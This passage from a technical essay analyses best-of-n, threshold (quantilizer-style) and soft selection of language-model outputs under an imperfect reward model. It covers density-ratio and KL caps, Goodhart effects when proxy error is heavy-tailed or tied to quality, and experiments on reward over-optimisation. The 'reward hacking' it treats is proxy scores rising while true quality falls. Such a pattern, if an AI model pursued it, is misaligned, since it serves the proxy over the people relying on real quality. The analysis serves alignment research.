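So the commenter who called best-of-n "almost as good" as a quantilizer is right about proxy reward and KL divergence, but not about the maximum density ratio. The difference in that ratio matters most if the proxy makes its worst errors on rare answers with very high scores. Another suggestion in the same discussion is to draw n answers and pick at random among the top few. Drawing 32 and picking one of the top two keeps the maximum density ratio at 16, and a server can generate all 32 in parallel. But this takes twice as many draws as a threshold with the same maximum ratio, and its mean percentile is 0.955, compared with 0.969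 for the threshold.

### Expected draws limit the selection pressure

In every row of the table, the maximum density ratio equals the average number of draws. When draws are independent, the density ratio cannot exceed that average, whatever rule the program uses to stop and to choose among the answers it has seen.

To prove this, let A be any set of answers, P(A) its probability under the base policy and N the number of draws the program makes. The program decides whether to make draw k after seeing only the earlier draws. If it does make draw k, that draw therefore lands in A with the usual probability, P(A). The expected number of draws that land in A is

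the sum over k of P(N ≥ k) × P(A) = E[N] × P(A).

This is a case of Wald's identity, after the statistician Abraham Wald. The output can be in A only if at least one draw landed in A, and the probability of at least one such draw cannot exceed the expected number of them. Therefore

P(output in A) ≤ E[N] × P(A).

If the base policy gives a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 draws, a program that averages 16 draws returns it in at most 0.16% of runs. (The same inequality underlies the guarantees about harm discussed later.) Since A can be any set, no density ratio exceeds E[N], and since KL divergence is an average of logarithms of density ratios,

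KL ≤ ln E[N].

The threshold rule reaches this limit because every answer it returns has a density ratio of 1/a = E[N]. Best-of-n has a lower KL divergence because its density ratio reaches n only at the very top of the score range. The cap and Taylor's result together imply that no rule averaging 16 draws can have a mean score percentile above 0.969. So for a given average number of draws, no rule gets more proxy reward or applies more selection pressure than a threshold.

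Goc and Flamich (2024) proved essentially the same inequality for a data compression problem in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*. Two parties share a list of random samples, and the sender transmits the position of one chosen so that it follows a target distribution. The expected number of samples this takes is at least the maximum density ratio between the target and the original distribution. An appendix extends the proof to programs that go back and choose an earlier sample, which covers best-of-n.

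The cap holds only if each draw comes independently from the base policy, which may not be true in a real system. If the program shows the model its previous answer and asks for a better one, the revision comes from a different distribution and the cap no longer applies. Every answer the program examines also counts as a draw. If a server generates a batch of 16, scores them all and returns the third, it has made 16 draws rather than three.

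The KL divergence averaged over prompts is at most the logarithm of the overall average number of draws, but the density ratio on a single prompt can be far higher than that average number of draws. Suppose a program takes one draw on each of 99 prompts and an average of 901 on the hundredth. Its overall average is 10 draws, but it can make some answers to the last prompt 901 times as likely.

### Softer ways to select

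A program can lower the selection pressure by sometimes accepting answers that fall below the threshold. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that passes or fails each answer. It shows that returning the first pass breaks any limit on the average density ratio that is lower than 1/a, where a is the fraction of answers that pass. For example, if 10% of answers pass and the limit is 5, returning only passes gives a ratio of 10. The paper's alternative accepts every pass and, in this example, about one failing answer in 21. By the paper's formulas, 70% of returned answers are then passes, and the program needs seven draws on average instead of 10.

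Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, is best-of-n with n chosen at random before sampling starts. It sets n to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. At μ = 15, it takes 16 samples on average and has a maximum density ratio of 16, a mean score percentile of 0.938 and a KL divergence of 1.78 nats. For any μ, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum for its mean percentile. Best-of-16 is about as close to its own minimum, so the main advantage of best-of-Poisson is that μ can be any positive number, whereas the n in best-of-n must be a whole number.

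Soft best-of-n keeps n fixed but picks among the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(βR). A larger β favours high scores more strongly. For scores between 0 and R_max, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound on the KL divergence of

ln[ n / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−β × R_max)) ].

For n = 16 and β × R_max = 2, this bound is 1.66 nats. As β grows, soft best-of-n turns into ordinary best-of-n, but the bound rises to ln 16 = 2.77 nats, which is no better than the general cap and well above the 1.84 nats that best-of-16 can reach. Neither Best-of-Poisson nor soft best-of-n saves draws by stopping when a good answer appears.

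### What if the number of draws is limited?

With a maximum of m draws, the program needs a plan for runs in which no answer reaches the threshold. The probability of such a run is (1 − a)^m. The average number of draws falls from 1/a to

[1 − (1 − a)^m] / a.

With a = 1/16 and m = 16, the program finds an acceptable answer in 64% of runs and takes 10.3 draws on average. The output depends heavily on what the program does in the other 36%.

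| If no answer reaches the threshold | Average draws | KL (nats) | Maximum density ratio | Mean score percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the best answer seen | 10.3 | 1.81 | 10.3 | 0.938 |
| Return a random rejected answer | 10.3 | 1.16 | 10.3 | 0.791 |
| Return one new, unscored draw | 10.7 | 1.23 | 10.7 | 0.802 |
| Abstain (figures for delivered answers) | 10.3 per request | 2.77 | 16 | 0.969 |

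If the threshold rule returns the best answer seen when none passes, it is very similar to best-of-16. Both return an answer from the top sixteenth of scores in 64% of runs, and their outputs below the threshold have identical distributions. They differ only within the top sixteenth, where best-of-16 returns the highest-scoring answer it found and the threshold rule returns the first. Adding a threshold at the top sixteenth to best-of-16, when answers are drawn one at a time, lowers the maximum density ratio from 16 to 10.3 and saves 36% of the draws, while the mean proxy-reward percentile falls only from 0.941 to 0.938.

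The random fallbacks bring the output closer to the base policy, but lose much more proxy reward. Algorithms that use them usually do so for mathematical convenience. The rejection sampler in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* returns an extra, unscreened draw, which follows the base policy exactly. Returning a random rejected answer instead gives slightly lower scores, because all of them are below the threshold. Any rule for choosing the rejected answer gives the same output distribution, as long as it ignores the scores. *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (2024) therefore returns the first sample instead of a random one, because its position takes fewer bits to transmit.

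Abstaining is different because some requests get no answer. Suppose that 10% of the answers above the threshold are bad. With no limit on draws, 1,000 requests produce 900 good answers and 100 bad ones. With a limit of 16 draws and abstention, they produce about 580 good answers, 64 bad ones and 356 abstentions. Abstaining reduces good and bad answers in the same proportion, so 10% of delivered answers are still bad.

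The limit does not change how far the delivered answers are from the base policy. They still come only from the top sixteenth of scores, so the density ratio is 16 and the KL divergence is 2.77 nats. This is consistent with the cap if a refusal counts as a possible output, because the probability that a request returns any particular acceptable answer rises only 10.3-fold. For delivered answers alone, the relevant number is draws per delivered answer, which is 10.3 / 0.644 = 16.

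Even with a limit of one draw, the answers the program delivered would have the same distribution as with no limit, but it would refuse 15 requests in 16. If users resend a refused prompt until they get an answer, they are running the unlimited threshold rule themselves.

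## What happens to true quality as the threshold rises?

Raising the threshold always raises the proxy reward of the returned answer, but the effect on true reward depends on how the proxy errs. In the three cases below, true reward keeps rising, falls back to the level of an answer drawn without selection, or peaks early and then falls.

The threshold rule returns a random answer from those scoring at or above τ, so its expected true reward is the average U of those answers. The error is R − U.

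### Normal error

Gao and colleagues prove that when true rewards and errors are both normal, the expected true reward rises by Var(U) / [Var(U) + Var(error)] for each extra point of proxy reward. In the earlier example, where the two are independent and standard normal, half of any score is error on average, so the expected true reward rises at half the rate of the proxy and never falls.

The mistake here is to draw more samples than the improvement justifies. The table compares the naive rule, which puts raw proxy scores into the reservation equation, with the rule that halves them first.

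| At c = 0.01 | Naive rule | Rule using expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the proxy scale | 2.92 | 2.55 |
| Average draws | 52 | 28 |
| True reward of the answer | 1.72 | 1.56 |
| Total sampling cost | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Net result | 1.20 | 1.28 |

The naive rule returns a better answer, but the improvement of 0.16 costs 0.24.

### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain that when quality and error are normally distributed, each extra point of either is harder to find than the last, so a very high score most likely comes from some of both. With heavy tails, each extra point is easier to find than the last, and a very high score usually comes almost entirely from one source, which is error if errors have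 the heavier tail.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that

E[U | U + error ≥ t] → E[U] as t → ∞

under these conditions:

- U and the error are independent, and U has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential. This means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- The tail of U is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t. Formally, t^p × P(U > t) / P(error > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

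The quantity on the left equals the true reward of a threshold rule with τ = t. As the threshold rises, the accepted answers become no better on average than random ones.

The proof starts from the fact that an answer with true reward v passes the threshold t only if its error is at least t − v. When the error is heavy-tailed and t is large, the chance of such an error is almost the same for every moderate v, so the moderate answers that pass have roughly their original mix of true rewards. The rest of the proof shows that no other answers matter in the limit. Very bad answers are rare and need even larger errors. Answers that combine high quality with a large error need two unusual events, while moderate answers need only one. Answers good enough to pass with little help from error are much rarer than large errors, because the true reward U has the lighter tail.

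Conversely, Kwa and colleagues also prove that true reward grows without limit if U has no upper limit and the error's tail is so thin that P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows. Neither theorem covers exponential error, which falls between their conditions. If U is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, direct calculation shows that true reward levels off at 1.

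The first theorem applies, for example, when true rewards are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and errors have a Pareto distribution with index 2 and minimum 1. In this case, for τ of at least 2, the average number of draws is exactly τ² − 1, and the average true reward of the accepted response is approximately 2/(3τ).

| τ | Average draws | KL (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 (best) | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.366 |
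| 3 | 8 | 2.08 | 0.227 |
| 10 | 99 | 4.60 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 9,999 | 9.21 | 0.007 |

At c = 0.01, the naive reservation equation gives τ = 100. The program would use up 100 points of reward on sampling to gain 0.007.

Thomas and Kwa call this outcome "catastrophic", meaning that selection achieves nothing. A commenter on their post objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad. If the error is independent of true reward, ending up there is also the worst that can happen, apart from the extra sampling. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to the post, gives a short proof. For any given error, an answer passes only if its true reward is above some level, and discarding the answers below that level cannot lower the average true reward.

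Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with independent errors for n up to 65,536. With normal errors, true reward rose across this whole range. In five of the six combinations with lognormal or Student-t errors, true reward peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000, and in the sixth it peaked near the top of the range. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, true reward never rose significantly above zero.

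Real reward models may have light-tailed errors. When the same team scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B reward model, the scores looked approximately normal, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. The test provides little evidence about scores rarer than one in 16,000, but few stopping rules would draw that many samples.

### Error that depends on quality

Independence is a strong assumption. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post gave the example of smiling faces, which ordinarily indicate happy people but would mean nothing in a world full of smiling dolls. This kind of error appears only where the proxy has been pushed far from ordinary cases, so it does not behave like random noise.

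Raising the threshold can lower true reward even when the proxy's errors are unbiased and light-tailed, if their size varies with quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards are standard normal. Answers with true rewards between −1 and 1 get normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other answers are scored without error. The selected answer's average true reward peaks at about 0.74 near τ = 1, which takes 2.7 draws on average, and falls to 0.32 at τ = 4, which takes 55. Only about one draw in 30,000 has a true reward of at least 4, and mediocre answers reach that score through error far more often. If every answer had the same error distribution, average true reward after 55 draws would be 1.10, so the proxy's greater accuracy on the best answers makes the selected answers worse.

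The limit of true reward in this example is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. Among the mediocre answers, those with true rewards near 1 need the least error to pass, and at extreme thresholds this advantage determines which ones pass. But true reward recovers too slowly for this to help. At τ = 10, which takes over two million draws on average, it is back to only 0.57.

When the reward model's error depends on true quality, the selected answer can also be worse than a random one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) constructs a case in which true reward falls without limit, although the error has mean zero and the same small variance at every level of quality. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), large errors tend to occur on low-quality answers, and selection drives true reward to zero.

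### A reversal at the top of the scores

Over-optimisation is easiest to analyse by plotting true reward against the percentile of the proxy score, u. Suppose true reward equals u up to u = 0.9, then falls in a straight line to 0.5 at u = 1. A random answer then has an average true reward of 0.475.

Raising the threshold slightly removes the answers that sit right at it. The average of the remaining answers goes up if the removed ones were worse than average, and down if they were better. At the best threshold, therefore,

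**true reward at the threshold = average true reward above the threshold.**

For a threshold at percentile q, up to 0.9, the average true reward above it is (0.475 − q²/2) / (1 − q). Setting this equal to q gives q² − 2q + 0.95 = 0, so q = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.776. At this threshold, the rule takes 4.5 draws on average, and the responses it accepts have an average true reward of 0.776.

True reward peaks at the 90th percentile, but the best threshold is well below that. A threshold at the 90th percentile would accept only answers at the peak and higher-scoring answers that are worse, with an average true reward of 0.7.

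For best-of-n, weighting each percentile by the density ratio n × u^(n−1) gives

true reward = n/(n + 1) − 0.5 + 5 × (1 − 0.9^(n+1)) / (n + 1).

The best whole number is n = 7, with a true reward of 0.731. As selection gets stronger, both rules fall towards 0.5.

With a sample cost, the condition becomes

true reward at the threshold = average true reward above it − c/a.

This is the earlier reservation equation with true reward in place of proxy reward. In the example, the solution is q = 1 − √(0.05 + 2c). At c = 0.01, the best threshold is the 73.5th percentile, which gives a net true reward of 0.735.

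Suppose that the proxy reward is the percentile itself. At a cost of 0.01 per sample, the naive rule sets the threshold at percentile 0.859 and nets 0.682. If the cost falls tenfold to 0.001, the naive rule raises the threshold to percentile 0.955 and its net falls to 0.567, while the best threshold nets 0.772.

Someone who knew the whole curve could do even better by also rejecting the highest scores. Accepting only percentiles between 0.8 and 0.925 gives a true reward of 0.85 and takes eight draws on average.

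### Equal KL divergence, unequal results

The table below applies the rules from the previous section to the normal example, the Pareto example and the reversal. Best-of-16 and the threshold in the next column both have a KL divergence of 1.84 nats.

| Error | Random answer | Best-of-16 | Threshold, same KL (6.3 draws) | Threshold, same draws (2.77 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, normal | 0 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.39 |
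| Independent, Pareto | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Reversal at the top | 0.475 | 0.686 | 0.764 | 0.625 |

The reward scales differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. At equal KL divergence, best-of-16 returns better answers than the threshold rule under normal error and worse ones in the other two cases. With 16 draws on average, the threshold rule is the best of the three under normal error and the worst in the other two cases. A developer therefore cannot tell from a KL budget alone how much true reward selection will gain or lose, or which rule to use.

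If scores are continuous, and ignoring the compute used for sampling, no choice of n can achieve a higher true reward than the best single threshold, whatever the proxy's errors look like. Given the second-highest score in a best-of-n run, the winner is distributed like a random base-policy answer that scores above it. Best-of-n therefore behaves like a threshold rule with a random threshold, and its true reward is a weighted average of the true rewards at many different thresholds, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The same is true of Best-of-Poisson and soft best-of-n, because their density ratios never fall as the score rises, and any rule with that property is a mixture of thresholds.

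This guarantee applies only to the best threshold. A badly placed one can do much worse than best-of-n, which spreads its bets over many.

### What experiments with best-of-n found

Gao and colleagues provided the classic measurements in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and reward measured relative to the base policy, the gold reward under best-of-n followed the curve

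gold reward = d × (α − βd).

True quality rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The formula for this curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when tested up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so true quality fell less at high n. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to ordinary noise, and most of β to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Their identity for normal error supports this, since such noise could not have made the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues similarly conclude from their tail tests that if errors are light-tailed, the decline probably comes from dependence between error and quality.

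This formula can't be assumed to hold for a threshold's KL divergence, because Gao and colleagues fitted it to best-of-n. A rough conversion between the two methods uses the number of draws. Define an answer's rarity as ln(1/p), where p is the chance that one draw scores at least as high. The returned answer's average rarity is ln N + 1 for a threshold that takes N draws on average, and about ln n + 0.58 for best-of-n with a large n. If true reward changes gradually with rarity, a threshold averaging N draws should perform about as well as best-of-n with n = 1.5N. A best-of-n curve that peaks at n = 150 would suggest a threshold that accepts about 1% of draws.

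*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how the peak gold reward depends on the amount of training data. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and n up to 8,192, and increased the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which implies steeply diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment barely distinguishes the two. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

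Their theory assumes normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. It limits the gain of any policy that learns about quality only from the comparisons to

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a prompt. For a threshold, K = ln(1/a), so this limit stops rising once the average number of draws reaches 1 + 2pM. In practice p is hard to know. The formula also limits only the gain and does not show how far true reward can fall. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, and selecting harder on such a proxy does no harm on average.

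### Can true reward peak more than once?

A single peak would make tuning much easier, because a developer could raise n or τ until true reward began to fall and then stop. For methods with one strength setting, such as n, Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the expected value of any bounded, non-negative true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point as the setting changes. The theorem has two main conditions. Stronger selection must shift probability steadily towards higher scores, and the derivative of the log density with respect to the setting must rise strictly with the score.

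This leaves four patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline ("reward hacking"), decline followed by improvement ("reward grokking") and immediate decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites these patterns to argue that an imperfect proxy need not produce any particular one. For example, a constant error does not change how the answers rank.

As printed, the theorem is too broad. Suppose that true reward is 1 for score percentiles from 0.5 to 0.9 and again above 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. The true reward of best-of-n is then

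0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n.

| n | 1 | 3 | 10 | 45 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

True reward rises, falls and rises again, although it is bounded and non-negative and best-of-n meets the theorem's conditions.

Samuel Karlin proved that averaging a fixed function over a suitable family of distributions cannot add sign changes, but the proof wrongly applies his theorem to a function that changes with n. The theorem does apply to the slope of the true-reward curve along the percentile scale, which is fixed. It follows that the true reward from best-of-n cannot have more turning points, as n increases, than that curve has. If the curve rises to one peak and then falls, as in the reversal example, the true reward from best-of-n has at most one peak.

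The threshold rule doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires every distribution in the family to cover the same range of scores, but raising τ removes scores from the range. The density ratio is also flat above the threshold, so raising τ doesn't change the log density more at higher scores.

A separate argument leads to the same result when the true-reward curve has one peak. Above the peak, answers that score higher than the threshold have lower true reward than answers at the threshold, so raising it always lowers the average. Below the peak, true reward rises with the score, so the average is at a maximum wherever it equals the true reward at the threshold. Two maxima would need a minimum between them, so the average can have only one. With the earlier two-peaked curve, however, the average true reward is 0.80 for a threshold at the median, 0.01 at percentile 0.9 and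 1 at percentile 0.999.

Whether real curves have several turns depends partly on averaging. Gao and colleagues combined many prompts to produce their smooth curves, and they report that individual questions are much less regular. When they asked one model "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n returned "A sponge" at n = 10, with a gold score of 0.48, a tornado at n = 100 (−0.34), and a pothole at n = 30,000 (0.55). These are single answers, so chance explains some of the variation. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, which shows that it is itself a proxy. Averaging can hide turns like these, but it can also create them, because prompts that peak at different values of n can add up to a curve with several peaks.

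### Tuning to the peak with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm HedgeTune looks for the turning point. It needs a calibration set of answers with both proxy and true rewards, which could come from a stronger but more expensive judge. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and then finds the setting at which the slope of expected true reward is zero. For best-of-n, the condition is

∫ U(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1,

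where U(u) is the true reward at percentile u. The algorithm rounds the solution to a whole number. It has similar conditions for soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson.

A zero slope can also mark a minimum. In the two-peaked example, the slope is zero near n = 3 and again near n = 45, where true reward is at its lowest. A developer with the calibration data can avoid choosing a minimum by calculating true reward over the whole range of settings and picking the setting where it is highest. For a threshold, the developer would sort the answers by proxy score and average the true rewards of those above each possible cutoff.

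Khalaf and colleagues illustrate HedgeTune with a toy curve in which true reward is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), scaled to peak at 1. Best-of-n reaches its highest true reward, 0.68, at n = 12 or 13. Applying the threshold condition to the same curve gives a cutoff near the 86.5th percentile, which takes 7.4 draws on average and yields a true reward of 0.80.

The team's synthetic experiment is close to the reversal example. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and scored them with a reward model, treating those scores as the true rewards. The proxy gave the same scores except at the top, where they reversed the order so that better summaries scored lower. They counted a selection as successful if it beat a random summary by at least 10%. Under both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, the success rate rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak. When the reversal affected only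 the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature was about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. Because the team built this failure into the proxy, the experiment shows only that the algorithm works when a proxy fails in this way.

The second experiment used proxy reward models whose errors arose from training. These had 44 million parameters and were trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger gold model, with either no label noise or 25% of the labels wrong. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Over-optimisation was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. In some runs, true reward fell from the start, so it was best not to select at all. In others, it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n. Where true reward peaked, tuned soft best-of-n reached about the same level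 and then stayed nearly flat as n grew.

These results support tuning the threshold against measured true rewards rather than assuming that true quality will rise and then fall. Other recent work, including *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), assumes that it usually does, and that paper proposes more pessimistic scoring as a remedy. For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) attributes the eventual decline to wrong answers having a heavier upper tail of scores than right ones.

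## When answers are simply right or wrong, is it better to stop at the first pass or take the top score?

Stopping at the first answer that passes the threshold usually returns a correct answer more often than best-of-n does with the same average number of draws. The exception is when the scorer gives many of its very highest scores to wrong answers. A strict threshold can then do worse than best-of-n, although a looser one does better than both.

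In this section, true reward U is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The threshold rule's expected true reward is therefore its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

### Why more draws cannot raise precision

Let p be the chance that a single draw from the base policy is correct. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that pass, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass. A draw is correct and passes with probability p × TPR. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p) × FPR. The acceptance probability, a, is the sum of the two, so

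precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR].

Here are three thresholds for an invented verifier on a prompt with p = 0.3.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Average draws (1/a) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 79% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.02 | 6.1 | 91% |
| Strict | 0.05 | 0.02 | 34 | 52% |

The number of draws does not appear in the formula. Draws are independent, so on a given prompt an answer that passes on the fiftieth draw is exactly as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. If the program may take at most m draws, it returns a correct answer with probability

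precision × [1 − (1 − a)^m],

a formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, also derives. Extra draws raise only the second factor, the chance that anything passes. At the loose threshold, the program returns a correct answer 27% of the time with one draw, 57% with three and 78% with ten, and it can never exceed 79%.

Only a change to the threshold, the verifier or the model can raise the ceiling. Moving from the loose threshold to the medium one helps, because it removes 80% of the wrong answers that passed and only 44% of the correct ones. Moving on to the strict threshold removes 90% of the remaining correct answers and none of the wrong ones. It also takes more than five times as many draws, and the answer it returns is right only slightly more than half the time.

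If the verifier only reports pass or fail, with R = 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the reservation equation becomes a × (1 − τ) = c. For any sample cost c below a, τ is between 0 and 1, so the program stops at the first pass. Lowering c therefore doesn't make the rule stricter or change its precision.

### Average precision and precision at the top

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nothing passes, and ends at the top right, where everything does. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are

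[p / (1 − p)] × (TPR / FPR),

and TPR / FPR is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the point on the curve. Ignoring the cost of sampling, the best threshold is the one with the steepest such line. The slopes for the three thresholds above are 9, 25 and 2.5.

The slope of the curve itself at a given score is how many times likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to receive exactly that score, so it determines the precision of answers with that score. A threshold depends on the average precision over all scores above it, whereas best-of-n depends more and more on precision at the very top as n grows, because the winning answer comes from there.

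In the example, the three thresholds divide the scores into four bands.

| Score band | Correct (share of all draws) | Wrong (share of all draws) | Precision within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strict threshold | 1.5% | 1.4% | 52% |
| Medium to strict | 13.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Loose to medium | 12% | 5.6% | 68% |
| Below the loose threshold | 3% | 63% | 5% |

If correct and wrong answers within each band have the same distribution of scores, best-of-n is correct 59% of the time at n = 3 and 76% at n = 6, compared with 79% and 91% for thresholds that take about the same number of draws. Its accuracy peaks at 82% at n = 11, when the winner most often comes from the second band. As n increases further, the winner comes from the top band more often, and accuracy falls to 69% at n = 34 and 54% at n = 100, approaching 52% in the limit.

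At 34 draws, best-of-n beats the strict threshold by 69% to 52%. It may still find no answer in the top band and return one from the better band below.

### When does stopping at the first pass win?

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this reversal cannot happen if the ROC curve is concave. In that case, stopping at the first pass is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same expected number of draws. A concave curve gets flatter from left to right, which means a higher score is never weaker evidence of correctness than a lower one. The example violates this condition because answers in the top band are less reliable than those just below.

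The proof uses Jensen's inequality, and its idea can be put simply. In best-of-n, a given draw is returned if it outscores the other n − 1. The highest of those other scores acts as a threshold for that draw, and it varies from run to run. On average, a draw gets past it with probability 1/n. Compare this with a fixed threshold that also passes one draw in n. Both rules return a correct answer with probability

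n × p × TPR,

where best-of-n uses the average TPR over its varying thresholds. If the ROC curve is concave, each further loosening of the threshold lets in fewer extra correct answers than the last. The runs in which the varying threshold is lenient therefore gain less than the strict runs lose, and the fixed threshold comes out ahead or level.

Stopping at the first pass can be much more accurate than taking the top score from a similar number of draws. With a perfect verifier and a 30% chance that each draw is correct, stopping at the first pass always gives a correct answer and takes 3.3 draws on average. Best-of-3 is correct 66% of the time and best-of-4 76%, because sometimes none of the draws is correct.

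Concavity also rules out over-optimisation. Dorner and colleagues write the accuracy of best-of-n as

1 − (1 − p) × n × ∫ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF, for F from 0 to 1,

where ψ(F) is the chance that a draw fails at the threshold with false-positive rate F. The integral covers the ways in which a wrong answer can outscore everything else. They prove that with a concave curve, this accuracy never falls as n rises, and that the accuracy of the threshold rule never falls as the threshold rises. So when Dorner and colleagues compare the two rules under this condition, a stricter setting can waste draws but cannot make the answers worse.

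Whether real verifiers meet the condition has to be tested. Normally distributed scores meet it if they have equal spread for right and wrong answers and the right ones score higher on average. But if wrong answers' scores are more spread out, as in one case in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, the curve bends the wrong way near the origin, where the thresholds are highest.

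### The same limit, and no way to see it coming

With enough draws, the two methods converge. If the ROC curve leaves the origin with slope s, Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy of both approaches

p × s / (p × s + 1 − p).

In the example, s = 2.5, which gives the 52% above. If only correct answers score above some level, both methods approach 100%, and the threshold rule reaches 100% with a finite average number of draws.

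The precision ceiling also applies to some kinds of reinforcement learning. If the reward is a pass/fail verdict and the model is penalised for moving away from the base policy, the best policy converges to the output of the threshold rule as the penalty shrinks to zero.

Results from a few draws say very little about this limit. Early gains depend on other parts of the ROC curve. Going from one draw to best-of-2 adds

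p × (1 − p) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

to accuracy, where AUROC is the area under the whole curve, or the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. For the threshold rule, the early gains depend on the top right corner, where the verifier rejects only the worst answers. The limit depends on the bottom left.

Suppose a developer has tested only thresholds no stricter than the loose one, which gives 79% accuracy at 2.9 draws, and the ROC curve is a straight line over that range. If the curve then follows a different straight line to the origin, accuracy stays at 79% however strict the threshold becomes. If the original line continues, accuracy reaches 100% at only 3.75 draws. The curve is concave in both cases. If it doesn't have to be concave, accuracy could also fall to zero, because the highest scores could all belong to wrong answers.

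The same is true of best-of-n. Changing the ROC curve only at false-positive rates below δ changes the accuracy of best-of-n by at most (1 − p) × n × δ. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.0001, the change at n = 100 is at most 0.7 percentage points, which few experiments could detect. But that part of the curve determines the limit of accuracy as n grows. If accuracy rises smoothly up to n = 100, that trend alone gives a developer no reason to expect it to keep rising.

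### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested their results on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH500 (harder competition problems). They used Qwen3 and Llama models to write the answers and to check them. The checking model reasoned through each answer, then rated it from 0 to 10. In many tests, they averaged five ratings.

The team generated and scored 1,000 answers to each of a handful of GSM8K questions, most of which the small Qwen3-1.7B model had got wrong. The formulas predicted the accuracy of both methods closely, but this is mainly a check on the mathematics, because the team estimated the ROC curves from the same answers that they resampled to measure accuracy. The shapes of the curves were more informative. On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-n accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged widely. On another,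 stopping at the first pass consistently beat best-of-n even though one verifier's ROC curve was not quite concave, so small departures from concavity may not matter much.

They then ran both methods on the full test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B checking them. The threshold rule allowed up to 25 draws, and a question counted as wrong if no answer had passed by then. On both datasets, the threshold rule was more accurate than best-of-n when the average number of draws was low, but best-of-n caught up as the average rose. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well at low compute but differed noticeably at higher compute.

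The theorem covers one question at a time, but the full datasets contain many. A single threshold for all questions leads to more draws on questions where high scores are rare, whereas best-of-n draws the same number of samples for every question. Some of the threshold's advantage could come from this difference and some from the effect in the theorem, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

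Coarse ratings also limit how strict the threshold can be. Even when the rule required the maximum score, it often stopped after a few draws because many answers got full marks. Such a rule can use more draws only by rejecting some of those answers at random, which gains nothing. With large n, best-of-n likewise chooses at random among answers tied for the top score.

### Keeping the output close to the base policy

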